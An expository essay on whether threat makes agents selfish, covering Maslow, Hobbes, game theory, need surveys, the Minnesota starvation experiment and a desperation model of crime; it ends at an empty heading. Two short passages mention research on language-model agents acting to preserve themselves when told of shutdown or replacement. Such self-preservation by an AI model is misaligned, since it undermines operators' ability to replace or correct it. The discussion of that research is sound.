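# Does threat make agents selfish? Hierarchy-of-needs and self-interest models tested on people and artificial agents

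## The claim that threat makes agents selfish

The claim that threat makes agents selfish is a prediction that an agent whose survival is at risk will drop its concern for others and look after itself. In psychology, the prediction draws on the hierarchy of needs. Abraham Maslow's *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) ranks hunger and safety before love and esteem. Readers can easily conclude that starving or frightened people have no concern left for others. Economists can reach a similar prediction through game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Political philosophy has had a version since the seventeenth century. Recently, the designers of a 2026 benchmark extended the prediction to machines, citing Maslow to explain misconduct by language models.

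A threat here means a credible prospect of death, serious loss or, for an artificial agent, shutdown or replacement. For example, a farming household might have six weeks of flour left after a failed harvest, with the next crop ten weeks away. In ordinary years it lends flour to its neighbours and gets it back. If threat makes agents selfish, this year the household will refuse them and may steal from them if it can, and neither old debts nor the shame of turning away a friend will hold it back. Parts of this prediction could be true without the others. The household might think about flour all day and still lend some.

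### What Maslow wrote

Maslow sorted human goals into five sets of basic needs. Physiological needs include food, water and sleep. Safety needs are for protection from assault, illness and disorder, and for a predictable world. Love needs are for affection, both given and received, and for a place in a group. Esteem needs are for self-respect and the respect of others. Self-actualization is the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming.

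Maslow calls the priority of one need over another prepotency. An unmet lower need dominates attention and behaviour, and a higher need usually emerges only when the lower one is fairly well satisfied. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food more than anything else. In this theory a satisfied need no longer motivates, so hunger stops driving that person once they have eaten.

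The selfishness prediction got its force from Maslow's description of a man in extreme and chronic hunger. The man's intelligence, memory and habits become tools for getting food. He dreams about food, remembers food, and loses interest in poetry or a new pair of shoes. His view of the future also changes, and he imagines Utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Maslow writes that the man may dismiss freedom, love, community feeling and respect as "fripperies" because they do not fill the stomach. Maslow makes a weaker version of this claim about safety, that a person in extreme and lasting danger may live almost for safety alone.

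Maslow follows his description of the starving man with a warning that readers tend to leave out. He accepts that such cases occur but disputes that they are general. Life-and-death hunger is rare in most known societies, he says, partly because culture serves to prevent it. He attributes the contrary impression to the heavy use of laboratory rats in research, since rats have few motives beyond the physiological. He thinks that judging human goals by behavior under extreme deprivation gives a lopsided view of human nature. His warning concerns only how common such hunger is, so he doesn't withdraw his description of how a starving man behaves. That description still matters to a theory of behavior under threat, which is about these rare cases.

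Maslow also denies that a need must be wholly satisfied before the next one appears. He illustrates this with invented figures for an average citizen, who is satisfied 85 per cent in physiological needs, 70 per cent in safety, 50 per cent in love, 40 per cent in self-esteem and 10 per cent in self-actualization. The higher need emerges gradually. It may not be visible when the lower need is only 10 per cent satisfied, but may have emerged by 5 per cent when the lower need is 25 per cent satisfied. Under this theory, members of a household on half rations would still want friends, unlike the starving man.

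He also holds that most acts have several motives. People eat for comfort as well as to fill the stomach, and one could in principle find all five needs in a single act. He claims only that a person deprived of two needs will *want* the more basic one, and he adds: "There is no necessary implication here that he will act upon his desires."

Maslow lists seven kinds of exception to his order of needs, including innately creative people who create despite unmet needs. Another is a man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect. After starving for six months or so, he may take the job back even if it means losing that self-respect, which supports the ranking. Martyrs are harder to explain, since they give up everything for an ideal. Maslow suggests that people whose basic needs were met early in life, especially in the first two years, develop an unusual ability to bear deprivation later.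 He also allows for a rival tendency, in which people long used to relative starvation are partly hardened to it, and leaves the balance between the two to future research.

These exceptions make the theory more believable and harder to refute. If a starving woman gives away her bread, that doesn't refute the ranking, because she may have wanted to keep it or had a secure childhood. Only a pattern across many people could count against it. Maslow acknowledged that the theory came mostly from clinical experience and that sound data were lacking, and he offered it as a framework for research. Psychologists later tested the ranking with surveys.

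Maslow's 1943 paper does not explain selfishness. Its last page lists "the theory of selfishness" among the problems he had no room to treat. He comes closest when he remarks that a man who now longs for affection may forget that he once sneered at love when he was hungry. But he describes frightened people as turning to others, which is not generosity but is very different from each person fending for himself. The endangered child clings to its parents, and the adult who feels permanently unsafe looks for a protector or a stronger person to depend on.

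In later writings Maslow came closer to predicting that threat makes people selfish. Sosteric (2026), in *Eupsychian Theory I*, quotes a posthumously published essay in which Maslow expects people to show altruism, generosity and trust "under good conditions", meaning above all that their basic needs are met. The claim that bad conditions bring out something worse is Sosteric's paraphrase, and Sosteric is building his own theory on it. But Maslow's own words elsewhere support the paraphrase. In *Toward a Psychology of Being* he treats cruelty and malice as violent reactions to the frustration of basic needs, not as innate tendencies. His notes on management extend the idea to whole societies. In O'Reilly's *The Balance of the Forces toward Growth and Regression*, he argues that managers who trust their workers are assuming good fortune, and that their principles would not survive an atomic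 catastrophe. He then asks what simple economic scarcity would do. O'Reilly's *Regressive Forces* includes Maslow's list of things that push people backwards, among them too few goods to go round, threats to basic needs and anything that increases fear.

Those remarks are conjectures, and they rest on a different mechanism from prepotency, the 1943 idea about what occupies a hungry person's mind. The later idea is that frustration and fear make people treat one another worse, which could be true even if the ranking of needs were wrong.

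Popular versions reduce all this to a rule. Simply Psychology's *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs* opens with the statement that people must satisfy lower needs before they can attend to higher ones, but qualifies it later. The familiar pyramid, which encourages the strict reading, is not Maslow's. Sosteric traces it to Charles McDermid, who proposed it in a business magazine in 1960.

### Three claims that travel together

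Someone who says that threat makes people selfish may mean any of three things.

The priority claim is that agents direct their attention and effort to survival needs when those needs are unmet. This is close to what Maslow argued in 1943. The selfishness claim adds that agents meet threatened needs at other agents' expense. The reversion claim, the strongest of the three, is that social and moral motives stop guiding behavior altogether under threat.

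The priority claim does not entail the selfishness claim. A hungry parent with a hungry child may think of nothing but food, walk all day to find some, sell the furniture to buy more, and give most of it to the child. Food has taken over the parent's attention and effort, which fits the priority claim, but only the parent has lost by it. The selfishness claim needs two more premises: that the agent can meet the need only by taking from others or withholding from them, and that no other motive stops the agent from doing so. The first premise depends on the situation, and the second is the point in dispute.

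A defender of the strict reading could object to the example. If love is a frippery to the starving, the parent should have stopped caring about the child, and a parent who still cares refutes the ranking. Maslow's strongest sentences about the starving man support this objection. But he counts maternal responses among the physiological drives, along with fatigue and sleepiness, so on his own terms feeding a child may belong on the bottom level. He ranks kinds of need and does not claim that people can be driven only by their own hunger.

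The reversion claim is stronger still. Suppose the farming household steals flour from strangers but not from its cousins, and repays an old debt to the miller. It has met its need at others' expense, so the selfishness claim fits. But kinship and obligation still influence what it does, so the reversion claim fails.

### Utility, self-interest and two games

The basic framework of game theory does not assume that people are selfish, though it is often criticised for doing so. It starts with an agent who can rank outcomes consistently. A utility function represents this ranking by giving outcome *x* a higher number than outcome *y* exactly when the agent prefers *x*. Under risk, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent's preferences can be selfish or unselfish, so a thief and a parent who would rather see their child fed can both be maximising utility.

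The prediction of selfishness comes from a further assumption, material self-interest, which is that an agent cares only about its own material payoff in food, money or points. Many applied models use this assumption because material payoffs are easy to observe and it yields definite predictions. It is a claim about agents' motives, and it can be false.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers the payoffs, the row player's first, are:

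| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who defects gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

The argument holds if the numbers are utilities. If they are days of food, it also requires material self-interest. Suppose a player values her own food plus some fraction *a* of the other player's. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*a* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she does better by cooperating when *a* is above two thirds. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 5*a* and defecting is worth 1 + *a*, so she does better by cooperating when *a* is above one quarter. She therefore always defects when *a* is below one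 quarter and always cooperates when it is above two thirds. Between those values, her best choice is the opposite of the other player's. Whether the same food payoffs create a dilemma thus depends on how much the players care about each other.

If the selfishness claim is about motives, it means that threat lowers *a*. A model that fixes *a* at zero cannot test this, because its agents are selfish even without threat. It can show only how threat changes the behavior of selfish agents, and that change may go in either direction.

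In a stag hunt, cooperating is best if the other player cooperates, and defecting is best if the other defects. Two hunters can bring down a stag together for 4 each, or either can catch a hare alone for 3, but a hunter who waits for the stag without a partner gets 0. Going for the stag therefore has the higher average payoff only if the partner's chance of staying is above 75 per cent. If a scare lowers each hunter's estimate of that chance from 80 to 70 per cent, both go after hares. An observer who saw cooperation collapse under threat might put it down to selfishness, though neither hunter has come to care less about the other.

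### Hobbes and the reasonable first blow

The older philosophical version rests largely on the same kind of mistrust. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes imagines people living without a power that can keep them all in order. They are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by trickery or by joining with others. Equal ability gives them equal hope, so two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot share it. Anyone who plants or builds can expect others to come and take it. The most reasonable defence is anticipation, which means mastering others before they grow dangerous. Because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, the rest, who would have been content "within modest bounds", have to attack as well. The result is a war of all against all, in which Hobbes counts a known readiness to fight as war, as well as the fighting itself.

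Hobbes names three causes of quarrel: competition for gain, diffidence (his word for distrust) and glory. Diffidence is the one that turns peaceful people into aggressors. He also says that nothing is unjust in the state of nature, because justice needs law and law needs a common power. This sounds like the reversion claim, but it is about what justice requires, not what fear does to a person's conscience.

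In the same chapter, Hobbes also describes fear leading people to cooperate. The weak who league together against the strong are people in the same danger, and fear of death comes first in his list of the passions that incline men to peace. In chapter 14 he concludes that a man should lay down his right to all things "when others are so too", and that doing so alone would only make him prey. This reasoning fits a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating if the others do. In a single prisoner's dilemma, a materially self-interested player would keep his weapons even after everyone else had put theirs down.

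### Kinds of threat, and what would count as evidence

"Threat" can mean an imminent danger, such as a fire or an attack, or a lasting shortage. In an imminent danger, people have minutes to act and are usually still strong. Whether one person's escape prevents another's depends on how wide the door is. A lasting shortage weakens people over weeks and makes them compete for the same goods, but it also gives them time to agree on rules for sharing or to plan a theft. Maslow's starving man faces a lasting shortage, so how people behave in a burning building is only indirect evidence about him.

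When the threat is a hostile opponent, the danger comes from someone who also makes choices. Striking first may be advantageous, and so may loyalty to one's own side. A soldier can be merciless to the enemy and share his last water with a comrade, so "selfish" is a poor description unless we say towards whom.

Language-model agents are large language models that choose actions in an environment, often through software tools. They can be threatened with shutdown through information, such as a message saying that their operators will replace them. Researchers use "self-preservation" to describe an agent acting to protect its own continued operation, without implying that it feels fear or has needs. Maslow's account is based on the deprivation of a living body, and nothing in a message about replacement obviously corresponds to that. If an agent behaves as a threatened person might, the hierarchy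 of needs does not by itself explain why.

If the priority claim is true, agents should shift their attention and effort towards a threatened need as deprivation deepens. A handful of martyrs would not count against the claim, but many starving people who kept thinking about and working on things other than food would.

Testing whether threat makes agents selfish requires choices that can leave someone else worse off, and a comparison with similar agents who are not under threat. A hungry man eating his own bread is not evidence of selfishness, because he takes nothing from anyone. A fall in giving is ambiguous, because people with less have less to give. A household that lends a tenth of its flour in both good and bad years lends less in a bad year, but it has not become more selfish. Refusals to lend and thefts would support the claim if they rose with the threat by more than the smaller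 store explains. Sharing that holds steady or grows would count against the claim that threat makes agents behave selfishly. Their motives might still be self-interested, since a purely self-interested household will also lend flour if it expects to need some back.

The reversion claim is the easiest of the three to refute. It predicts that under serious threat, kinship, promises and fairness stop making a difference, so people would take from their own children as readily as from strangers. If people consistently treated their children differently from strangers, the claim would be false, even if theft were common. One terrible story from a famine or a shipwreck cannot establish the claim, because it is about what threatened agents generally do.

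## Surveys and reviews that tested the hierarchy of needs

Psychologists mostly tested Maslow's ranking of needs by giving questionnaires to employees. *Maslow Reconsidered*, a 1976 review of the results by Mahmoud Wahba and Lawrence Bridwell, found little support for the ranking. Psychologists still cite the review as the main evidence that the hierarchy failed its tests. But some of the studies it covered could not have provided much evidence for or against the ranking, and they mostly involved people with jobs and enough to eat.

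### What the early studies could show

Ten of the studies used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questionnaire items whose answers rise and fall together across people. If Maslow's five needs are distinct, the items about them should form five groups. Wahba and Bridwell found no consistent evidence of five groups.

Even if factor analysis had found five perfect clusters, it would not have shown which need comes first. Schimmack (2023) points out in *Maslow's Hierarchy of Needs: An Empirical Perspective* that factor analysis works on differences between people, while Maslow's theory is about the average order of needs. If a hundred people all wanted food more than friendship by the same margin, Maslow would be right about every one of them, but a factor analysis would have no differences to analyze.

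In three other studies, people ranked the needs themselves, which is a more direct test. According to Schimmack, none of these studies produced Maslow's full order.

The hierarchy of needs predicts that people value most the needs that are least met, so those who feel least secure should rate security as most important. In surveys taken at a single time, Wahba and Bridwell found no clear evidence of this pattern for any need except self-actualization. The hierarchy also predicts that people's priorities shift after a need is met. Testing this properly requires following the same people over time, and the few studies that did this found no support for the prediction.

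These failures count against Maslow's theory as an account of work motivation, but they tell us much less about how people respond to threat. Many of the researchers used a questionnaire by Lyman Porter, who left out physiological needs because he reasoned that managers had already satisfied them. A manager who feels insecure about a promotion faces a much milder threat than the starving man Maslow described.

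### Asking people what matters most

A more recent ranking study, *Linking individual differences in satisfaction with each of Maslow's needs* (Montag, Sindermann and colleagues, 2020), included the bottom level and analysed answers from 850 people who filled in a German online survey. Participants ranked the five needs from 1 (least important to them) to 5 (most important). They also answered 50 questions about how satisfied they were with each need, on a scale the researchers converted to run from 1 to 6.

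| Need | Average importance | Average satisfaction | Place in Maslow's order of priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belonging | 3.64 | 4.29 | Third |
| Physiological | 3.27 | 4.07 | First |
| Safety | 2.88 | 4.33 | Second |
| Esteem | 2.66 | 4.34 | Fourth |
| Self-actualization | 2.54 | 4.32 | Fifth |

Montag and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the order of the pyramid, partly because participants did not share the view they attribute to Maslow, that self-actualization is the most important need. This misreads Maslow, whose principle of prepotency gives priority to the needs at the bottom. Under that principle, four of the five needs came out in the order he would expect, and only belonging was out of place.

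Belonging's first place is interesting but hard to interpret. Schimmack suggests that people may overlook a need they have already met when asked what is important to them. Maslow could say the same, since in his theory a satisfied need no longer motivates. The satisfaction scores don't settle the matter. Participants were least satisfied with their physiological needs, but that category includes sex as well as hunger and thirst, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean they were hungry.

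In 2023, Schimmack got a different result from 129 students at the University of Toronto Mississauga. On average they ranked the needs exactly as Maslow did, and over 40 per cent put physiological needs first. He calls this the best evidence so far for the theory, but stresses that individual rankings differed, with some students putting self-actualization above physiological needs. The ranking exercise comes from his own textbook and is meant to make students think about Maslow's theory, so some students may have known the expected answer.

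In both studies, people reported what they valued while sitting at a screen, and they were presumably not starving. A person can sincerely rank family above food on a questionnaire and still hide food from their family during a famine.

### Well-being in 123 countries

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener analysed a much broader sample, using answers that 60,865 people in 123 countries gave to the Gallup World Poll between 2005 and 2010. Gallup asked, for example, whether people had lacked money for food or shelter in the past year, whether they felt safe walking alone at night, and whether they had friends or relatives to count on in trouble. Other questions covered respect, mastery (learning things and using one's skills) and autonomy. Tay and Diener compared the answers with three measures of well-being: how people rated their lives overall,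 how often they had positive feelings and how often they had negative ones.

Tay and Diener found that the link between each need and well-being was largely the same whether or not the other needs were met. A strict reading of Maslow predicts an interaction, in which the link between friendship and well-being is weak among people who cannot afford food and strong among those who can. Tay and Diener also found that food and shelter were most closely tied to how people rated their lives, while social ties and respect were most closely tied to positive feelings.

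Diener told the University of Illinois News Bureau that Maslow's theory was "largely correct", because fulfilling the needs Maslow listed was associated with happiness in cultures worldwide. He said the important departure from the theory was that people could report good relationships and self-actualization even when their basic and safety needs were not completely met.

That finding rules out a crude version of the hierarchy in which hungry people gain no well-being from friendship. It is weaker evidence against Maslow's own theory, in which higher needs emerge gradually. Someone who ran short of food money twice last year is poor but may have enough to eat on the day of the interview. Well-being also differs from motivation. A hungry man may enjoy an evening with friends and still spend all of the next day looking for food, which would be consistent with the priority claim.

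Temperament also affects how people answer such questions. In Montag and colleagues' German survey, participants who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel worry and distress, were less satisfied with every need. The correlations ranged from −0.32 for belonging to −0.61 for esteem, with −0.51 for physiological needs. If anxious people give low ratings to both their friendships and their lives, the two ratings will be correlated even if friendship has no effect on well-being. This is less of a problem for factual questions, such as whether there was money for food.

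### Six months of hunger in Minnesota

None of these surveys reached people in the state Maslow described. Ancel Keys's laboratory at the University of Minnesota came much closer when it put 36 volunteers on a famine diet near the end of the Second World War. According to *They starved so that others be better fed* (2005), a retrospective on the experiment, the researchers wanted to learn what semi-starvation does to people and how to feed civilians who had gone through it.

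The volunteers were conscientious objectors. Keys, Brozek and colleagues (1945) say in *Experimental Starvation in Man* that they chose the men for their health and emotional stability, and that church committees vouched for their integrity and interest in relief work. The men ate normally for three months, averaging 3,150 calories a day. For the next six months they averaged 1,755, mostly from bread, potatoes, cereals, turnips and cabbage. This was a cut of 44 per cent, which a Macmillan psychology textbook rounds to half. Time, reporting on a later paper from the same laboratory, gave the starting figure as 3,492 calories. One man left because of a urinary disorder and the staff dismissed another for psychological reasons. The other 34 lost an average of 24 per cent of their body weight.

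Keys and colleagues describe the men's "overwhelming preoccupation" with food, which spread to farming, gardening and dietetics. The men collected recipes and read cookbooks, according to the Macmillan textbook, and one said the best parts of a film were the scenes where people ate, while love scenes were "completely dull". The men lost interest in sex early. This is very close to Maslow's description of the hungry man and is the best support for the priority claim in any of this research.

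Hunger changed what the men wanted to think about more than their ability to think. They felt that their minds had slowed, but they scored about as well on intelligence tests as before. Keys and colleagues attribute that feeling to lethargy and depression, which left the men able to reason when tested but seldom interested in doing so. Some men were preoccupied with food only for a time, then rebelled against being ruled by an "animal instinct". Several of these men became almost violently irritated when others talked longingly about food.

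The men also grew silent, and found company tiring, dull and too much trouble. In conversation each man tended to talk about his own symptoms and weight. By the end ordinary social relations had "dwindled to almost zero". Confinement and constant testing might explain some of this, and the experiment had no well-fed control group living under the same rules. But the laboratory had kept other groups of volunteers for long periods, and Keys and colleagues say that none had withdrawn nearly as much.

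In describing how the men treated one another, Keys and colleagues mostly report withdrawal and bad temper. Small incidents annoyed the men disproportionately, and some bitterly resented the constant talk of food. The nearest they came to burdening others was neglecting their work. Each man had about 15 hours of housekeeping or laboratory duties a week, and towards the end the men often did these carelessly or skipped them. The staff put this down to weakness and apathy, which is plausible because the men's average time to exhaustion on a treadmill had fallen from 245 seconds to 52.

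This kind of withdrawal fits the idea that hunger narrows a person's concerns, but it is not selfishness in the sense meant here, because a man who stops chatting with his friends out of exhaustion takes nothing from them. There are also signs that the men's commitments survived. Several dreamed vividly of breaking the diet and felt great remorse in the dream, which would be odd if hunger had suppressed their consciences. Dreams are slight evidence, though, and the staff had picked men with unusually strong consciences.

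A larger limitation is that the experiment gave the men little to gain by taking from one another. The staff set each man's ration separately and adjusted his bread and potatoes every week to keep his weight on a planned curve. A man who stole a companion's bread would have gained weight and risked a smaller ration the next week. The men also knew that the hunger would end on schedule and that doctors were watching over them. The experiment therefore provides a good deal of evidence about hunger and attention, but little about how starving people divide food.

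### A hierarchy with other people built in

Douglas Kenrick, Vladas Griskevicius, Steven Neuberg and Mark Schaller proposed a different hierarchy in *Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (2010). They asked how each motive had helped human ancestors survive and reproduce. From bottom to top, their levels are immediate physiological needs, self-protection, affiliation (forming and keeping friendships and alliances), status, finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They removed self-actualization as a separate level.

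The levels are ordered mainly by when motives develop over a lifetime. They overlap in the authors' drawing because earlier motives remain after later ones appear, and circumstances can trigger any of them. An angry face may trigger self-protection, and a crying baby may trigger parental care. *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* explains that Maslow's hierarchy is instead the order in which people have to satisfy their motives, with the higher ones depending on the lower.

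The two theories therefore make different predictions about danger. Suppose two friends are walking home and a stranger attacks one of them. On a strict reading of Maslow, the other friend runs because his unmet need for safety takes priority over friendship. On Kenrick's account, the attack triggers self-protection, but seeing a friend in trouble may trigger affiliation at the same time. If the stranger had attacked his child, the parenting motive would be triggered too. Maslow could also account for a parental response, since he counted maternal responses as physiological.

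Affiliation may be part of self-protection. Montag and colleagues suggest that the need to belong arose because groups are safer. Daphne Bugental's evolutionary scheme, which *Toward a comprehensive taxonomy of human motives* also summarises, goes further and treats keeping safe as the purpose of attachment. On these views, a frightened person has a reason to move towards others, as Maslow thought a frightened child does.

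Motives that evolved to protect children, mates and allies give people no particular reason to protect strangers, so an evolutionary account most naturally predicts that concern for others will narrow under threat but not disappear. This narrowing would contradict the reversion claim, and the selfishness claim would be true of only some relationships. The account is weak because it doesn't predict which motive will win when two are triggered at once. Whether the friend runs or stays to fight, someone could explain the choice afterwards by claiming that the motive behind it was triggered more strongly.

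Most of the objections psychologists published alongside Kenrick's paper were about the top of the pyramid. Christopher Peterson and Nansook Park asked what had happened to self-actualization. Selin Kesebir, Jesse Graham and Shigehiro Oishi argued that a theory of human needs should start from what is distinctive about humans, not from what they share with other animals. Sonja Lyubomirsky and Julia Boehm pointed out that parents are often no happier than people without children, which makes it puzzling to put parenting at the top of the pyramid. Their objection is stronger if the pyramid is a guide to fulfilment than if it is a list of what evolution equipped people to do.

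Montag and colleagues also criticize later work using Kenrick's motives for omitting the disposition to explore and seek things out, which was one of the best predictors of self-actualization in their own data. The later researchers probably left it out because it is not a social motive.

### What nobody measured

Tay and Diener's data include people who had run short of money for food and also had friends to count on. These people would have given Gallup the same answers whether they shared meals with those friends or lived off them. A question about available help measures what a person can receive, but does not measure what they give or take. Importance ratings have the same limitation, since a man can value his family highly because he expects it to feed him.

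Keys measured hungry men accurately for six months, but his experiment did not directly test whether hunger makes people selfish. It could have done so if his staff had put a single basket of bread on the table each evening and left the men to divide it.

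## Mathematical models in which threat makes agents defect

In a mathematical model, unlike in Keys's experiment, agents can gain by taking from others, and the modeller can raise the threat while holding everything else fixed. Modellers have found three reasons for a threatened agent to defect. It may no longer expect to meet its partner again, theft may be its only quick way out of disaster, or it may expect the other side to attack first. In all these models the agents' concern for others stays fixed, usually at zero, so none of them tests whether threat makes agents care less about others.

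### A shorter future

Two households that lend each other flour every year are playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each does better in a single year by refusing to lend, but over many years each can make its lending depend on how the other has behaved. Robert Aumann argued in his 2005 Nobel lecture that equilibrium in repeated games, where each player's plan is the best response to the others' plans, can represent altruism, trust, loyalty and revenge.

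The simplest plan of this kind is the grim trigger. A player cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. Call the payoff for defecting on a cooperator *T*, the payoff for mutual cooperation *R* and the payoff for mutual defection *P*. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. If both players use the grim trigger, a player who goes on cooperating gets

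*R* + *wR* + *w*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects now gets *T* once and *P* in every later round, which comes to *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

*R*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*), which simplifies to *w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 for *T*, *R* and *P*, the weight must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A patient player with a weight of 0.9 cooperates, since cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14. If the players have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving each round, the weight falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, cooperating is worth 5.45 and defecting is worth 5.82. Both players now defect, though the payoffs within each round are the same and neither player has become less patient.

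The relationship continues only if both players survive. If each independently has a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that both survive is 49 per cent. A healthy household may therefore stop lending to a sick neighbour who will probably not live to repay it.

Cooperation breaks down in this way only if the danger lasts. If the players face a 50 per cent risk of death in this round only and are safe afterwards, cooperating now is worth 3 + 0.45 × 30 = 16.5, and defecting is worth 5 + 0.45 × 10 = 9.5. Cooperation pays because the survivors will have a long future together. It still pays at the start of four dangerous rounds in a row, but not at the start of five. A shrinking future therefore explains defection better in a long famine than in a fire.

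A known final round is even worse for cooperation. Neither player has a future to protect in the last round, so both defect. That leaves them nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from the start. *Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, discusses a similar problem for a chain store with outlets in 20 markets, which might fight the first competitor to deter the other 19. Fighting the first one deters the rest only if the store will still have a reason to fight later.

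The result also depends on the assumption that players care only about their own payoffs. Suppose each player values the other's food at a fraction *a* of his own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*a* and mutual defection 1 + *a*, so the required weight falls to (2 − 3*a*)/(4 − *a*). At a weight of 0.45, cooperation continues if *a* is at least 0.08, so a household that cares about its neighbour's bread one twelfth as much as its own would go on lending. If the chance of surviving each round drops to 40 per cent, *a* has to be about 0.21.

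A long future does not guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best response no matter how much they value future rounds. So the argument shows when threat removes the self-interested reason to cooperate, but it doesn't show that threatened people had been cooperating for that reason.

### Desperation

Some people steal even when they expect to live for decades and the punishment is severe. *Why do inequality and deprivation produce high crime and low trust?* (De Courson and Nettle, 2021) explains this with a desperation threshold, a level of resources that it is disastrous to fall below. The idea comes from models of animal foraging, in which an animal close to starvation should take risks that a well-fed one should avoid.

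At each step, an agent in their model chooses one of three actions. Foraging alone uses 1 unit of resources and returns 1, so the agent's resources don't change. Cooperating in a group of five uses 1 unit and returns 1.2 if nobody in the group exploits the others, or nothing if somebody does. An agent that exploits joins a cooperating group and tries to take what it has produced. It gains 5 units if it succeeds and loses 10 if a central authority catches it, which happens one time in three. On average, exploitation gains nothing, because two thirds of 5 equals one third of 10.

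De Courson and Nettle set the threshold at zero. An agent's fitness, the quantity it tries to maximise, rises linearly with its final resources, but the agent loses 5 units of fitness for every step it spends below zero. Resources also drift at random and are pulled part of the way back towards the population average at each step. De Courson and Nettle call the strength of this pull social mobility and normally set it at 0.1.

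They find the best action by dynamic programming, working backwards from the end. At the second-to-last step, they calculate which action gives the highest expected fitness for each combination of resource level and risk from other people. They then use those values to find the best action one step earlier, and repeat this until the answers stop changing.

Consider an agent at −3. Leaving out the random drift, its possible positions after one step are:

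| Action and result | Resources if punishment is 10 | Resources if punishment is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Forage alone | −3 | −3 |
| Cooperate, nobody exploits | −2.8 | −2.8 |
| Cooperate, somebody exploits | −4 | −4 |
| Exploit and succeed (two chances in three) | +2 | +2 |
| Exploit and fail (one chance in three) | −13 | −23 |

Doubling the punishment makes exploitation lose 3.3 units on average, but exploitation is still the only action that can lift the agent above zero in one step. If the agent looked only one step ahead and counted each unit of resources as one unit of fitness, cooperating with trustworthy partners would then be very slightly better than exploiting them. Successful cooperation gains only 0.2 units a step, though, so without help from the drift the agent would need 15 steps to reach zero and would lose 5 units of fitness at nearly every one. Exploitation looks much better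 once the agent counts those later losses. De Courson and Nettle found that raising the punishment to 15 or 20 had little effect on the point at which agents began to exploit.

Agents near the threshold of zero behave differently. An agent just below it may cooperate even with people it doesn't trust, because a single success would lift it above the threshold. An agent at 0.5 should forage alone even among trustworthy people, because being exploited once would drop it to −0.5. In this model, mild threat makes agents cautious and solitary, and only severe threat makes them steal.

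Further above the threshold, an agent should cooperate if its partners are trustworthy enough. An agent that cooperates puts in 1 and gets back 1.2 when cooperation works, so cooperation has to work at least 83 per cent of the time (1/1.2) to break even. If one person in ten exploits, an agent in a group of five has a 66 per cent chance that none of its four partners is an exploiter, which is too low. In a group of three the chance is 81 per cent, which is almost enough. Consistent with this, De Courson and Nettle found that smaller groups could keep cooperating in some populations where larger groups could not.

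They then simulated populations of 500 agents who all follow the best policy and judge how trustworthy others are by observing a sample of 50. Every population ended in one of two states.

In the poverty trap, about a tenth of the population or more exploits others at the start. Trust collapses, and the better-off agents switch to foraging alone, which produces no surplus. Average resources therefore never grow, and the desperate agents stay desperate and keep trying to exploit others. In the virtuous circle, exploitation is rare at the start. The better-off agents cooperate, average resources grow, and the few exploiters rise above the threshold and begin to cooperate too.

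Inequality alone can make the difference between the poverty trap and the virtuous circle. With average resources of 5.5, a standard deviation of 4 led to the trap and a standard deviation of 3 led to the virtuous circle. If resources are normally distributed, about 8 per cent of agents fall below zero in the first case and about 3 per cent in the second.

Without any punishment, the population always fell into the poverty trap. Above a certain minimum, harsher punishment did not help prevent the trap. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, it could even cause the trap, because an agent that tried exploitation once and failed lost so much that it had to keep exploiting. A very high probability of punishment worked better because it made some of the worst-off agents try cooperation instead. Very high social mobility also helped, since poor agents could expect to recover without exploiting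 others.

De Courson and Nettle stress that desperation differs from impatience. Their agents never choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. The two explanations also predict different responses to punishment. In the repeated game above, a fine of 1 for defecting on a cooperator would lower the required weight from 0.5 to one third, and players with a weight of 0.45 would cooperate again. The agent at −3 would steal despite an extra fine of 10. If threatened people respond readily to small penalties, a shorter future is the more likely explanation for their behavior.

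The strongest objection to the desperation model is that it leaves out most of what might stop a desperate person from stealing. Groups form at random at every step, so agents have no relatives, friends or reputations, as De Courson and Nettle acknowledge. Agents also cannot give or lend. If the agent at −3 could borrow 4 units from a neighbour, it would be safely above zero without risking punishment, and theft would lose its advantage. In the model, then, a desperate agent can meet its need quickly only by taking from others, which is one of the premises the selfishness claim depends on. That might be true of a stranger in a large city, but it is less likely for the farming household whose neighbours lend flour.

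The other main objection concerns the threshold. De Courson and Nettle cite ethnographic descriptions of peasants who fear a "subsistence crisis level", and experiments in which people take more risks when they are in danger of missing a target, but they say this evidence does not show that such thresholds are widespread. They also suggest that the threshold may be higher in richer societies, where people need more to live a normal life. The model could then apply where few people starve, but it would also be harder to refute, because a researcher could place the threshold wherever theft begins.

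De Courson and Nettle cite the Eastern Cherokee, who shared out casino royalties as an unconditional income, as evidence for their policy conclusions. Minor offending by young people in households that received the money fell markedly without any change in the justice system. The model predicts this fall, but the money could have reduced offending in other ways, for example by easing strain between parents. Researchers have since tested the model more directly in laboratory games and with household data.

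### How desperation spreads violence

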